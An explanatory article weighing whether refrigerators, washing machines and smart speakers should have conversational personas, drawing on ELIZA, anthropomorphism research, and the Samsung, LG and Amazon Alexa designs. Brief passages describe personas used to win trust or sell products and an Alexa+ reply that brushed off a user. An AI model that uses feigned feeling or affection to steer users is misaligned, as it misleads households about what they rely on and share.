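# Should household devices and appliances have conversational personas?

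## What a conversational persona is and which devices have one

A conversational persona is the consistent character a device presents to its users. It usually includes a name, a voice and a manner of speaking. It may also include claimed feelings or opinions, and a relationship with the user that continues across conversations. Phone assistants and chatbots have had personas for years. Household products can now have them too, because manufacturers can connect a refrigerator or a washing machine to a large language model. This is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce fluent language.

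People disagree about whether such products should have a character at all. Critics fear that a character leads people to rely on a device more than they should, to tell it more than they need to, and to go along with whatever its maker wants. Defenders think it makes a device easier and more pleasant to use, and that some people get real company from it. The disagreement is sharpest over embedded devices: physical products with built-in computing whose main job is something other than conversation, such as ovens, thermostats and refrigerators. (Companion robots and talking toys, which exist for company or play, are a different case.)

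### One question, four refrigerators

Suppose someone takes a pack of raw chicken out of the refrigerator and wants to know whether it is still good.

A refrigerator with buttons and a display helps a person only indirectly in deciding whether the chicken is still good to eat. It shows the temperature inside and perhaps a date that somebody typed in when the shopping arrived, but the person still has to judge the chicken by reading the label and smelling it.

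With fixed voice commands, the person can get the same facts without touching the panel, provided they know the right phrases. The device might answer "When did I add chicken?" but probably not "Is this chicken still good?", because nobody programmed it to recognize that question.

In open conversation, users can phrase a request however they like. If someone asks a refrigerator whether a pack of chicken is still safe to eat, it can ask whether the chicken is raw or cooked. It can then answer that the pack went in on Sunday, that raw chicken keeps for a day or two, and that this pack should be thrown away. It can say all of this in a flat, impersonal tone.

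The fourth refrigerator has a name, say Penny. Penny starts with the person's first name, says she is a bit worried about that chicken, brings up the bad night after the prawns last month, and says she would feel awful if it happened again. She then gives the same advice.

The third refrigerator is much more useful than the second, while Penny adds no information about the chicken. So a conversational interface, meaning control of a device through ordinary language, is a separate design decision from a persona, and a maker can ship the interface without the persona.

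Memory is harder to classify because the neutral refrigerator also keeps records, such as when the chicken went in or that somebody in the house can't eat nuts. These records become part of a persona when the device presents them as a shared past, as Penny does with the prawns.

### What a persona consists of

Makers build a persona out of humanlike cues, single design features that each invite people to see something human in a machine. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, mention names, voices, faces, conversational turn-taking, emotional language and first-person self-reference. For household devices a fuller list would run:

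- a human name
- a human-sounding voice, with an apparent sex, age and accent
- "I" and "me", where "this device" or no subject at all would do
- turn-taking, including follow-up questions
- small talk, such as greetings and jokes
- expressed emotion, from "sorry" to "I missed you"
- opinions and tastes
- the user's name, and references to earlier conversations as a shared past
- a social role, such as assistant, friend or nanny
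- a face, eyes or gestures, where the product has a screen or moving parts

Some features on this list help the device function. A refrigerator that can't ask whether the chicken is raw or cooked can't answer the question properly, and a spoken answer needs a voice of some kind. Penny's worry isn't needed in the same way. A maker who wants less persona can therefore drop some features without affecting the function but will struggle to drop others, so persona is better thought of as a matter of degree.

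Humanlike cues are part of a product's design, while anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human, happens in the user. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that robotics researchers constantly confuse the two. They combine them in a grid of four cases. People may attribute human qualities to a humanlike design, as its maker intended, or they may not. They may see a plain design as just a machine, or they may attribute moods and intentions to it anyway, as they often do with computers. Makers also don't control which human qualities people attribute. Phillips and de Visser imagine a robot that has eyes and moves away when a person approaches. One observer concludes that it is frightened, another that it is being polite, and a third, who knows how engineers build robots, suspects that the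 eyes play no part in its vision and are there to invite such interpretations.

Only experiments that change a persona's cues, such as the device's name, and keep everything else the same can give designers much guidance. A survey might find that people who see their speaker as humanlike also trust it more, but that wouldn't show that removing the speaker's name would lower their trust, since a trusting person may be inclined to do both.

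### Why people respond socially to machines

The most famous early case is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. The program imitated a psychotherapist over a typewriter terminal. As Weizenbaum (1966) explained, it scanned each sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence into parts around it and inserted a part into a stock reply. One rule matched any sentence with "you" followed later by "me", and turned "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you". When the program found no keyword, it printed a remark with no content or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

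Smithsonian Magazine quotes Weizenbaum as saying that some users had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew what it was, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum later wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The habit of reading more understanding into a program's words than is there is now called the ELIZA effect.

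People have relied heavily on this story, though it is only an anecdote. Wanting privacy doesn't show that a user is deluded, since people also want it when they write in a diary. Berry and Ciston (2024) found several versions of Weizenbaum's famous sample conversation in the archives and concluded that someone had tidied it before publication. ELIZA also wasn't a neutral interface, since it had a woman's name and a therapist's role, and it printed that it was sorry to hear the user was depressed.

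In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University ran controlled experiments and argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically, whatever they believe about computers. The claim became known as "computers are social actors". The central experiment, from 1994, tested whether students would be polite to a computer in the way they are to a teacher. A student usually speaks more kindly about a lesson when the teacher asks in person than when a stranger asks.

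In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the study using the original scripts. Each student sat at a desktop computer and read 20 facts about American culture. The students believed the computer was choosing facts to suit what they already knew, but everyone got the same 20. They then took a 12-question test. The computer marked the same eight answers correct for every student, and after each question it displayed messages praising its teaching. Students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "competent", "friendly" and "warm". Some did this on the computer that had taught them, and others used an identical machine in another room. The experimenters had removed nearly every humanlike cue. The computer had no voice or picture, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I".

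In 1994, students rated a computer 5.6 when they answered on that same computer and 4.5 when they moved to another one. They were apparently being polite to the computer, but each group had only ten students. When Heyselaar ran the comparison with 132 people, the rating was 5.7 in both groups.

Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology while it is new to them and stop once it is familiar. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and rated both its likability and their intimacy with it lower with each conversation. Another possibility is that participants today assume all computers share data, and so were polite on both machines. Or the original result may have been partly due to chance, which is always a risk with groups that small.

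Either way, the claim that everyone always responds socially to every computer looks too strong. *One size fits all?*, a robotics paper from January 2026, adds that people acted less considerately towards robots than towards other people. It is less clear how far Heyselaar's result applies to a talking refrigerator, because the participants took a quiz on a silent screen and never conversed with the computer. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, published in August 2026, notes the failed replication but still predicts that people will respond socially to chatbots, on the grounds that chatbots are newer and give richer social cues than desktop computers did.

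Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, tested dominant and submissive computer personalities on 48 people. They reported that a minimal set of cues was enough to create a personality, and that people responded to it as they would to a similar human one. Heyselaar thinks the rest of this research also needs direct replication, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this result. If it does hold, a personality takes little effort to create, and a maker could create one partly by accident through the wording of a device's replies.

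What the field needed was an account of why the same person pats one machine and ignores another. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed one in 2007, and it has become the standard theory. It has three factors. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, a study from November 2026, gives their formal names as elicited agent knowledge, effectance motivation and sociality motivation. In plainer words:

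People know more about humans than about anything else, so a thing that looks or sounds human brings that knowledge to mind. In an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches, Epley describes a driving simulator in which giving a car a name, a voice and a gender was enough for riders to treat it as having a mind.

People also want to understand and control what is around them, and treating a thing as if it had intentions is one way to predict it. For example, drivers who normally give their car no thought may shout at it when it won't start. In one experiment that Chicago Booth describes, people anthropomorphized gadgets more when the gadgets behaved unpredictably.

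The last factor is the need for company. Lonelier people were more likely to see human traits in Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away so its owner has to get up to silence it.

A manufacturer directly controls only the first of these. It has some influence over the second, since an erratic refrigerator will seem to have a mind of its own even if nobody named it. The third depends on the household. A family of five may see a device as a piece of furniture, while a man who lives alone may experience the same device, with the same cues, as something closer to a presence. Any rule about personas has to cover both households.

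### What the 2026 devices have

LG's conversational refrigerator can hold a conversation but, as LG describes it, has no persona. LG (2025) announced it in December 2025 as a product with conversational AI that would offer "tailored suggestions". At the IFA trade show in September 2026, LG (2026) let visitors talk to it and ask how best to store their ingredients. Neither announcement gives the voice a name, a character or feelings, so the product is close to the third refrigerator above. It was not yet on sale during the show, and LG had announced neither a price nor a release date, according to Ubergizmo's *Meet LG’s Next-Gen SIGNATURE* (2026).

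The publicity makes the machine sound more personable than it is. Reviewed's *LG Signature 2026 appliance debuts at CES quietly normalize AI* reports the company's slogan, "Affectionate Intelligence", and the September announcement introduces "A Refrigerator That Understands Natural Language". Freire and colleagues point out that this kind of grammar can partly act as a cue. When a machine is the subject of a verb such as "says", readers tend to imagine someone who means what is said.

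Samsung's Family Hub, a refrigerator with a 32-inch screen, has a little more of a persona. Its voice assistant is named Bixby, and Samsung (2026) published sample dialogues when it upgraded the assistant in May. Asked for round ice, Bixby replies, "I'm turning on the Sphere Ice mode." Asked to make the refrigerator cooler in hot weather, it asks at what outdoor temperature, then sets up a routine. Bixby refers to itself as "I", but the samples contain no small talk, opinions or feelings. Although it shows very little character, the Family Hub keeps a good deal of personal information. It can recognize household members by voice and show each of them their own calendar, birthday reminders and sleep summaries.

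Matei (2026) reported in *Samsun pushes Tizen 10 update to Bespoke home appliances globally* that Samsung's September update put Bixby on laundry machines as well as refrigerators. An interviewer in Tom's Guide's *'2026 could be a tipping point' for the smart kitchen* counted three AIs on the Family Hub (Amazon's Alexa, Bixby and Google's Gemini) and asked Samsung whether customers might find this confusing. A persona in the home is mostly a property of a software service, which can run on several appliances at once and share an appliance with competing services.

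Many people first encountered a named voice at home through a smart speaker. Amazon's Echo speakers answer to Alexa and Apple's HomePod to Siri. Alexa and Siri each have a name, a voice and a recognizable manner, so they are personas in the sense used here, though fairly light ones. Google's speakers respond to "Hey Google". A company's name suggests a persona less strongly than a person's name does, but the assistant still has a voice and calls itself "I".

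### Reliance, disclosure and stakes

Much of the argument over personas concerns trust calibration, the match between how much people rely on a device for a task and how reliably it does that task. For example, Samsung states in its small print that the Family Hub's camera system can't identify anything in the freezer and that users may need to check and correct the food list themselves. Someone who plans the week's meals from that list without ever looking inside relies on it too much, while someone who still reads every label after a year of correct entries relies on it too little. The worry about Penny is that her expressed concern for the user makes overreliance more likely without making the list more accurate.

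Overdisclosure means telling a device more than its task needs, or more than the user would choose to tell it if they knew where the information goes. For example, to judge whether chicken is still safe to eat, a device needs a date and perhaps whether the meat is cooked. A user who adds that they have been cooking for one since their divorce is overdisclosing.

A low-stakes device is one whose single errors, in its intended use, do little harm and are easy to correct. Examples of such errors are a lamp turning blue when its owner wanted yellow, or a refrigerator making the wrong shape of ice. A wrong answer about whether leftover chicken is safe to eat is more serious, because it can make somebody ill and a second command can't undo that. Open conversation widens the range of such questions. People keep insulin in refrigerators, for example, and a refrigerator that can discuss leftovers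 may well be asked about insulin too. "Low-stakes" therefore describes particular uses of an appliance better than the appliance itself, and a device can stop being low-stakes in the middle of a conversation.

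## The case for leaving personas out

People who want appliances without personas need only think that Penny carries some risk and doesn't help cook the chicken, not that the character is dangerous. Their case has developed piecemeal since the 1970s, and its strongest form is as follows.

1. A persona leads people to believe things about a device that are false, or that nothing supports. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023), in *Mirages*, argue that needless humanlike wording "can cause people to attribute humanlike cognitive abilities to systems". (Empirical.)
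2. Those beliefs change what people rely on the device for, what they tell it and what they buy. Trust grows as systems behave more like humans, Abercrombie and colleagues write, "whether or not the trust is warranted". (Empirical.)
3. An appliance can do its job without a persona. Its replies can "be functional and avoid social stylistic features", as Abercrombie and colleagues would prefer. (Mostly empirical, though people can disagree about what an appliance's job is.)
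4. Nobody should expose people to a risk of being misled without a good reason. (Ethical.)

A maker who adds a persona to an appliance should therefore justify it. In their review, Freire and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion, that designers should avoid humanlike cues whose implications "exceed what is required for the system to function effectively".

It seems fairer to ask the maker of a device to justify its persona than to ask the household to prove that the persona does harm. Nobody asks candle makers to justify scented candles, which are also risky and dispensable, but a person who buys a candle knows it can start a fire, whereas people don't notice when a persona misleads them. The maker also knows far more than the household about what the device can do and where its data goes, as Freire and colleagues point out, and it profits when people use the device more.

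The claim about false or unsupported beliefs doesn't require certainty about whether machines have minds. Freire and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that any AI system had subjective experience was 1% for 2024 and 25% for 2034. Someone who takes the higher figure seriously still has no evidence that a refrigerator's software worries about the food inside it.

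Marchegiani reaches a similar conclusion in fewer steps, in an argument that Freire and colleagues also set out. It starts from the empirical claim that conversational AI is likely to give users false beliefs about its human attributes. Such beliefs undermine autonomy because people then follow social rules that don't fit a machine, and their actions stop matching what they want. For example, someone in a hurry might let Penny finish a story because interrupting feels rude. On this view, that person has lost some autonomy, even if they never bought or revealed anything. The loss is very small, though, and would have to happen many times to matter much in a kitchen.

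### Weizenbaum's objection

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum turned against the uses people imagined for his program ELIZA. In a passage that Grimm reads aloud in *012 Computer Power and Human Reason* (2023), Weizenbaum describes what had shocked him. Some practicing psychiatrists thought the program could grow into nearly automatic therapy, and one group looked forward to a computer that would handle several hundred patients an hour. Many people believed ELIZA had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. Users also became emotionally involved with it very quickly. When he suggested setting up the system so he could examine everyone's conversations, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts.

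That episode is more informative than the story of his secretary, because the people who accused him had apparently typed things into a university computer that they didn't want its operator to read. But the therapist character may not be the only reason they did so. As Weizenbaum had explained in 1966, many people shared the machine at once, each with the illusion of being its only user.

He wanted to rule out, on ethical grounds, any project that would substitute a computer for "a human function that involves interpersonal respect, understanding, and love" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025). He added that his objection didn't depend on what computers could do, so the progress in language models since then doesn't refute it.

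It is less clear how much of this applies to a refrigerator. A refrigerator that tracks when the chicken went in does the job of a label, not of a person. But Penny's remark about feeling awful imitates something a parent or partner might say and mean. According to *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, Weizenbaum worried about this pretense of sympathy in a machine that was only following its program. His position counts against simulated concern in an appliance, even if the concern changes nobody's behavior. It gives much less reason to object to a name or a pleasant voice.

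He came closer to the general argument two months before he died in 2008, on a Davos panel where technology founders were praising digital connection. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recounts that he talked over the moderator to ask, "Do we need this?"

### From transparency to fewer cues

Telling people what is behind a persona is an alternative to removing it, but this may not stop them from feeling close to it. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper explained how ELIZA worked, with the stated aim of making readers re-evaluate the program. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users' sense of intimacy persisted even after he told them that ELIZA understood nothing.

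A British group also chose transparency as the remedy in September 2010, when two public research councils brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots. The group wrote five rules, later published in a journal as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). The rules apply to the people who design, sell and use robots, because the group thought responsibility always lies with humans. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls that the academics there were strikingly unanimous that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots, which left people confused about what robots are and open to manipulation by companies and governments.

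The fourth rule forbids designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". Boden and colleagues give the example of a robot toy. Once its owner has become attached to it, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs or desires, and charge the family for meeting them. To prevent this, they want users to have a guaranteed way to find out what the robot really is and perhaps what its maker built it to do. They found this rule the hardest of the five to word, and left open whether it meant a visible bar code on every robot, a public register that owners could search, or something else.

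This position is milder than the numbered argument. Boden and colleagues welcome toys that comfort people who can't keep a pet, and they think it is sometimes desirable for a robot to seem to have real intelligence. Penny could probably comply with the rule by carrying a clear notice, as long as the maker didn't use the character to exploit anybody.

Explaining how a conversational device works may not change how people respond to it. Freire and colleagues describe students who spent a week in programming workshops about conversational AI. Afterwards, the students rated Alexa as more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they didn't see it as significantly less human. If people still respond this way after learning how the technology works, a notice on the refrigerator door probably won't do much, and the maker would have to change the persona itself.

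Abercrombie and colleagues argue against "gratuitous" humanlike features and examine them in detail, from hesitations such as "um" to claims of having a family. In one example, a user asks a chatbot whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin. The chatbot accurately replies that, as an AI language model, it has no body or feelings, but it still sounds like a person because it uses "I" throughout and includes "I understand". In the rewritten version, the chatbot replies that language models have no physical form and that the data behind the model suggests many people enjoy sunshine.

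They also argue that no single feature makes a system humanlike. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Roger Scruton, in which a painter adds lines and patches of color until the viewer sees a face. Two experiments that Freire and colleagues report are consistent with this. In one, changing "the system" to "I" didn't make a system seem more human overall. In the other, a chatbot with a human name, informal language and conversational cues seemed more human than a machine-like version, though the experiment couldn't separate the effects of the individual cues. A maker could defend the name, the greeting and the "I" one at a time, each as harmless, and still end up with Penny, so the maker has to justify the whole character.

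Removing humanlike cues can also remove useful warnings. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" help stop people from overestimating a system's accuracy, though Abercrombie and colleagues note that such phrases also make the system sound more human. A refrigerator can mostly avoid this conflict by expressing doubt without "I", as in "The date on this pack may be wrong."

Abercrombie and colleagues cite an analysis of reviews of commercial voice assistants, which found that the only trait reviewers consistently wanted was agreeableness. In practice, this meant prompt and reliable answers. The finding somewhat supports the claim that an appliance doesn't need a persona, although people who review voice assistants may not be the people who would get the most from their company.

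Abercrombie and colleagues are less concerned about someone shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner for missing a spot than about a system that its makers sell as "empathetic" or as an oracle of all knowledge. By this reasoning, a talking refrigerator is more concerning when someone asks it about insulin than when it makes ice.

In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), all at Google Research, treat anthropomorphism as a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm and that organizations should identify and control. They don't seek to minimize it, and they note that it also has benefits. But they report that the industry has no accepted standards for developing humanlike features or for finding and reducing the hazards. Until it does, each product team has to use its own judgment, and a team that doesn't know which humanlike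 cues do harm has a good reason to start with few of them.

### Which risks reach the kitchen

Freire and colleagues group twenty-one concerns about humanlike AI into five categories. They wrote mainly about chatbots built on large language models, so only some of their concerns apply to household devices. The table sorts the main ones.

| Category | Applies to a household device | Presupposes a general chatbot or a workplace system |
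|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (what people believe and trust) | Overestimating what the device knows; accepting its answer without checking | Scientists mistaking good predictions for understanding |
| Affective (attachment and feeling) | Attachment; sympathy for feelings the device doesn't have; use of affection to influence the user | Unsafe replies to someone who confides thoughts of self-harm |
| Human agency (control over one's own decisions) | Flattery that sways a choice; treating a machine by social rules meant for people | Losing practice at writing and reasoning |
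| Normative (responsibility and moral status) | Blaming the character when the manufacturer is at fault | Debates about legal personhood for AI |
| Societal and institutional | Using a character to sell things or collect data | Bots that pose as people in politics; managers who defer to an AI's judgment |

The risk that a device will mishandle a conversation about self-harm depends on which subjects it will discuss. A refrigerator that discusses only food and its own settings is unlikely to get into such a conversation, but someone alone at night may well bring up self-harm with one that will discuss anything. Makers can reduce the risk by limiting the subjects or by making sure the device handles these conversations safely, and either would help whether or not the refrigerator has a persona.

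Several concerns that do apply to the home would remain without the persona. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, which Freire and colleagues describe, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems and could consult an AI assistant. Accurate advice improved their results, but faulty advice made them do worse than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave didn't test whether humanlike cues contributed. A nameless refrigerator with a flat tone might mislead people just as badly if it gave wrong advice about chicken, so this result isn't evidence against Penny in particular.

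Much of the research has the same gap. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that few of the studies they reviewed directly changed how humanlike a system appeared, so it is hard to tell how much of any harm comes from the humanlike presentation. They also accept that humanlike features can improve accessibility and ease of use in low-stakes products, and they reserve their stronger warnings for medicine, education, therapy and companionship. Their taxonomy is best read as a list of harms to check for in an appliance.

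### What is different about a home

A persona is harder to avoid in a household appliance than in a chatbot. People can close a chatbot when they are done with it, but a refrigerator stays in the kitchen all day, and they need it to store their food. Someone who grows tired of its persona can switch the persona off only if the maker has provided a way to do so.

Years of daily contact with a persona might deepen a user's attachment to it, or the user might stop noticing it. If Heyselaar is right that people stop responding socially to a technology once it is familiar, a persona would have its strongest effect in the first weeks. Freire and colleagues note that much of the existing evidence comes from short experiments or from surveys taken at a single point in time, neither of which can show what happens over years.

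Consent to a persona is harder to get in a home than on a phone. The person who bought the refrigerator may have chosen its persona, but the babysitter and the visiting grandfather didn't. Boden and colleagues wanted the facts about a robot to be available to everyone who deals with it, not only its owner. An explanation in the owner's phone app wouldn't meet that standard, because guests don't have the app.

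Children have even less say, and they are more likely to misunderstand the device. Research that Abercrombie and colleagues cite found that children overestimated the intelligence of voice assistants such as Alexa and were unsure whether they had feelings. Boden and colleagues suggest that supervision is sometimes the owner's job, as when a parent buys a robot for a child to play with. But supervising an hour of play with a toy is much easier than supervising every conversation with an appliance that a child walks past ten times a day.

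An appliance's software can change many times while the appliance stays in place, as it did when Samsung put Bixby on its laundry machines. Suppose a family has had five years of sensible advice from Penny, their refrigerator's persona, and an update then lets the maker promote its own water filters through the same name and voice. The family's trust came from the old software, and they cannot tell from listening that the advice now has a different purpose. A justification that was sound when the refrigerator left the shop may not cover what the persona does later, so the maker would need to justify it again when its role changes. An update can also remove a persona, but by then somebody in the house may miss it.

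## The case for giving devices a character, and the case for deciding device by device

Many designers of spoken interfaces would keep Penny or a similar persona. They think people hear a character in any voice, so a maker who doesn't design one leaves it to chance. They also argue that a consistent character makes a device easier to predict and learn, that customers ask for one, and that a friendly manner may help people who struggle with screens. Other designers and researchers doubt that one answer can suit an oven, a smart speaker and a bedside lamp, and would vary the amount of persona with the task, the user and the culture.

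### People will imagine a character anyway

This argument is older than the smart speaker. Michael Cohen, James Giangola and Jennifer Balogh wrote in 2004 that "there is no such thing as a voice user interface with no personality," a line that opens the chapter on personality in Dasgupta's *Voice User Interface Design* (2018). Giangola later made the same point at Google in its *Conversation Design*, and *Create a persona*, Google's guide for outside developers, repeats it almost word for word. The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, since it comes largely from one small circle of designers.

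Giangola's evidence is mostly about how people judge human speakers. In a 1975 study he describes, teachers assessed eight fictional students, each from a piece of written work, a photograph and a recording of speech. The impression from the recording, good or bad, outweighed opposite impressions from the other two. Giangola thinks people judge a talking watch in the same way. He also reports that voice interfaces supposedly designed without a persona score low on "friendly" and "helpful" and high on "boring", though he gives no figures.

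Researchers at the University of Waterloo had 20 people talk to Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant, describe each one's personality and create an avatar for it. According to Ryan, in *Does humanizing virtual assistants undermine consumer privacy?*, participants found Alexa genuine and caring and gave it dark, wavy hair. They found Siri disingenuous and cunning. All three assistants already had a designed voice and manner, and the researchers asked participants to describe a personality, so the study can't show what people would imagine about a refrigerator designed to sound flat. It suggests that makers have limited control over the personality people perceive, since Apple presumably didn't want Siri to seem cunning. Participants also thought Google Assistant, the only one of the three without a person's name, had a more pronounced individuality than Alexa.

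Even if the argument is right about voices, it doesn't justify a character like Penny. People may guess a speaker's age and temperament from a voice without believing that a refrigerator worries about them. A maker could accept everything Giangola says about speech and still choose a calm voice and write short, factual replies.

Under Google's guide, "practical and brief" would also be a persona. The guide treats a persona as a tool for writers, who pick four to six adjectives and sum up the character in a paragraph. The character can be an animal, an alien or an artificial intelligence, and Google advises against specifying its gender or age. So the dispute over whether a maker can remove a persona is partly about what the word means. Designers who say it's impossible are referring to the impression that any voice gives, while Abercrombie and colleagues mainly want to remove specific features,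 such as claims to understand or feel.

Speech Technology's *Revisiting the ROI of Speech* shows how widely designers' approaches to personas can differ. Walter Rolandi describes a persona as a by-product of vocal qualities such as pitch, intonation and pace. Blade Kotelly mentions that some designers invent a job, children and hobbies for a phone system. If Rolandi is right, a maker can shape the impression by adjusting the voice, without inventing a biography.

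### What a consistent character does for users

On a computer screen, pictures of folders and a recycling bin suggest what people can do. A voice has no pictures, and *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (2025) explains that designers use a persona in their place. Google's example is a banking app that behaves like an ideal bank teller. People know what tellers do, so they have a rough idea of what to ask. The persona also helps writers keep the replies consistent, because they can ask what the character would say in a new situation.

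Consistency is a benefit, but it can come from plain rules about wording. If a refrigerator always gives the date first and the advice second, the household will soon know what to listen for, whether or not the refrigerator has a name.

A familiar role can also mislead people. Google describes the ideal bank teller as trustworthy with money and personal information, and customers may expect the same of software in that role, whether or not it is trustworthy. Desai, Dubiel and Leiva (2024), in *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces*, cite research in which calling a voice interface an assistant raised people's expectations, and those who were disappointed used it rarely or gave up. They also describe an experiment in which Khadpe and colleagues told people that a chatbot was modelled on, for example, a "shrewd executive" or a "toddler". Roles that suggested competence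 attracted more new users, but after using the chatbot, people rated it better and were more willing to keep using it when its role had suggested less competence. An appliance that makes mistakes may therefore do better with a modest character than an expert one.

One argument for speech over screens is that someone with poor eyesight can ask a washing machine for a cool wash more easily than they can find the setting on a panel. Giangola adds that people already know how to speak, so a device shouldn't have to teach them commands. When a booking system mishears the size of a party, he would have it ask, "Sorry, how many people was that?" instead of giving the usual long apology and instructions on how to say a number. His version is quicker and more humanlike, and it would probably suit someone nervous of machines.

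Most of this help comes from ordinary language and good handling of errors, which the third refrigerator could also offer. Google's guidance gives no evidence that a character adds anything for older or disabled users. Older people do notice a device's manner. In a study cited by Desai and colleagues, older adults compared a formal voice interface to a librarian or a teacher and an informal one to an aunt or a friend. Those comparisons don't show whether the informal interface is easier to use.

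### How Amazon chose Alexa's character

Miriam Daniel, then an Amazon vice president responsible for Alexa, said her team wanted a character that was helpful, friendly, a little witty, intelligent, resourceful and humble, and based it partly on Amazon's staff and partly on its customers (VentureBeat, 2018). She said one of the biggest surprises after the Echo speaker came out in 2014 was how many questions people asked to find out about Alexa's personality. According to an Amazon article about its joke writers, customers chatted to Alexa between timers and weather reports and said they loved its personality, so the writers added some entertaining material, and later much more.

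Amazon also set limits on Alexa's persona. *The Alexa Personality*, its guide for outside developers, describes Alexa as friendly without being "chummy" or "fawning", and says its humor must never get in the way of the task. Alexa "isn't a person, but has a persona". The approved reply to "I love you" is a mild thank-you. If asked about its gender, Alexa replies that an AI doesn't have one, although VentureBeat had reported in 2018 that Amazon considered Alexa female.

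These rules answer some of the critics' objections, but one sample reply is harder to defend. When asked whether it has a crush, Alexa calls itself "a bit sentimental" and names R2D2, the *Star Wars* robot. Amazon says the joke reinforces that an AI has no human love interests. But a five-year-old may believe that Alexa really is sentimental and that R2D2 was its first crush.

Writers could check each of those replies in advance. Amazon has less control over Alexa+, the newer version that runs on large language models. Del Rey (2025), in *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, describes asking it for help with a music problem and expressing surprise when it told him to unplug his device. Alexa+ replied, in effect, that this was his problem. Asked about the exchange, Panos Panay, Amazon's head of devices, said that people want "a little personality" from an assistant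 and that where the boundary lies is an interesting question. The argument for designing a character was that a device would otherwise end up with an accidental one, but this exchange suggests that even a designed character can now behave in ways its maker did not intend.

### Do customers want it?

When Amazon introduced optional styles for Alexa, it said that personality is one of the things customers love most about the assistant. One of the styles, Brief, drops the small talk because customers had asked for shorter answers. GeekWire's reporter welcomed Brief with relief. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* quotes a user who wrote, "I don't want an assistant with attitude".

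Daniel Rausch, Amazon's vice president in charge of Alexa, said in TechRadar's *Enough chit-chat* that people engage with Alexa+ two to three times as much as they did with the original. But Alexa+ also understands requests better and can order groceries or a taxi, so the increase is weak evidence that people like its personality. The evidence supports only the claim that some customers enjoy a character and others find it tiresome, and it doesn't show how many are in each group.

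Makers have been fairly open about their own reasons for wanting customers to like a character. In *Hear It from a Skill Builder*, a guest post on Amazon's developer blog, Levin (2018) writes that a persona can turn "an interaction to a relationship" and raise engagement and conversion, the share of users who go on to do something such as buy a product. She advises developers to begin with the emotion they want customers to feel, which might be trust for a financial app or a sense of empathy for a health app.

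Alexander Stojanovic, then an eBay vice president, said on the same 2018 panel as Daniel that the difference between a 1970s toaster and Alexa was a personality and an emotional connection, and that the future belonged to whoever built the deepest such connections with customers. Billy Brush of Alexa's personality team says the team's mission includes getting customers to see Alexa "more as a companion than just a utility device".

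Some people who promote personas agree with the critics that a persona makes users more trusting. This worries Abercrombie and colleagues, but Levin sees it as a reason to create one. The tone of her financial app could win a customer's trust before the customer had checked any of its figures.

The designers may be right about usability despite their commercial motive, and companies have seen far more real conversations with household devices than any laboratory has. But their accounts here are mostly anecdotal. Their stated aims also vary. Daniel hoped in 2018 that Alexa would become more like a friend, companion or colleague. Rausch now says that Alexa isn't meant to prolong conversations for their own sake, and that it should help people put their "people friends" first.

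### Deciding device by device

People who would decide case by case can accept much of what both sides say. A character that helps with a bedtime story may be a nuisance when somebody wants the lights off. *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* looked at commands, requests for information, social talk and recovery from errors, and found in a study of 130 people that they preferred different characters for different situations. Another 91 people then compared a standard assistant with a voice interface that changed character to suit the situation. They enjoyed and liked the changing interface more and were more inclined to adopt it, though individual tastes differed.

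Preferences also depend on the subject. Desai and colleagues found that frequent users of voice interfaces liked a doctor persona better than a health encyclopedia, but had no clear preference between a financial advisor and a calculator. Both sets of experiments measured people's impressions, and neither showed whether people relied on the device to the right degree. That people most enjoy a humanlike character when they ask about their health would worry someone concerned about overreliance. A persona that changes with the task is also less predictable than the consistent one Google wants.

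Different users may also prefer different characters. Desai and colleagues describe an experiment with in-car voices in which people liked and trusted a character more when its personality resembled their own. This is a reason to let people choose, since one character is unlikely to resemble everybody in a family of four. It is also a reason for caution, because people can trust a voice more for resembling them even when its directions are no better.

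Amazon already varies Alexa by country. Daniel explained that its favorite beer can't be the same in Germany as in the United States, and that customers in India expect a Bollywood film star and an interest in cricket. These changes adapt the character to each country, but they don't address whether people there want as much personality. The default persona may not be neutral either. Desai and colleagues report that Pradhan and Lazar (2021) argued in *Hey Google, Do You Have a Personality?* that the default voices of commercial assistants often resemble those of white Western women, and that putting female personas in subordinate roles can reinforce existing biases.

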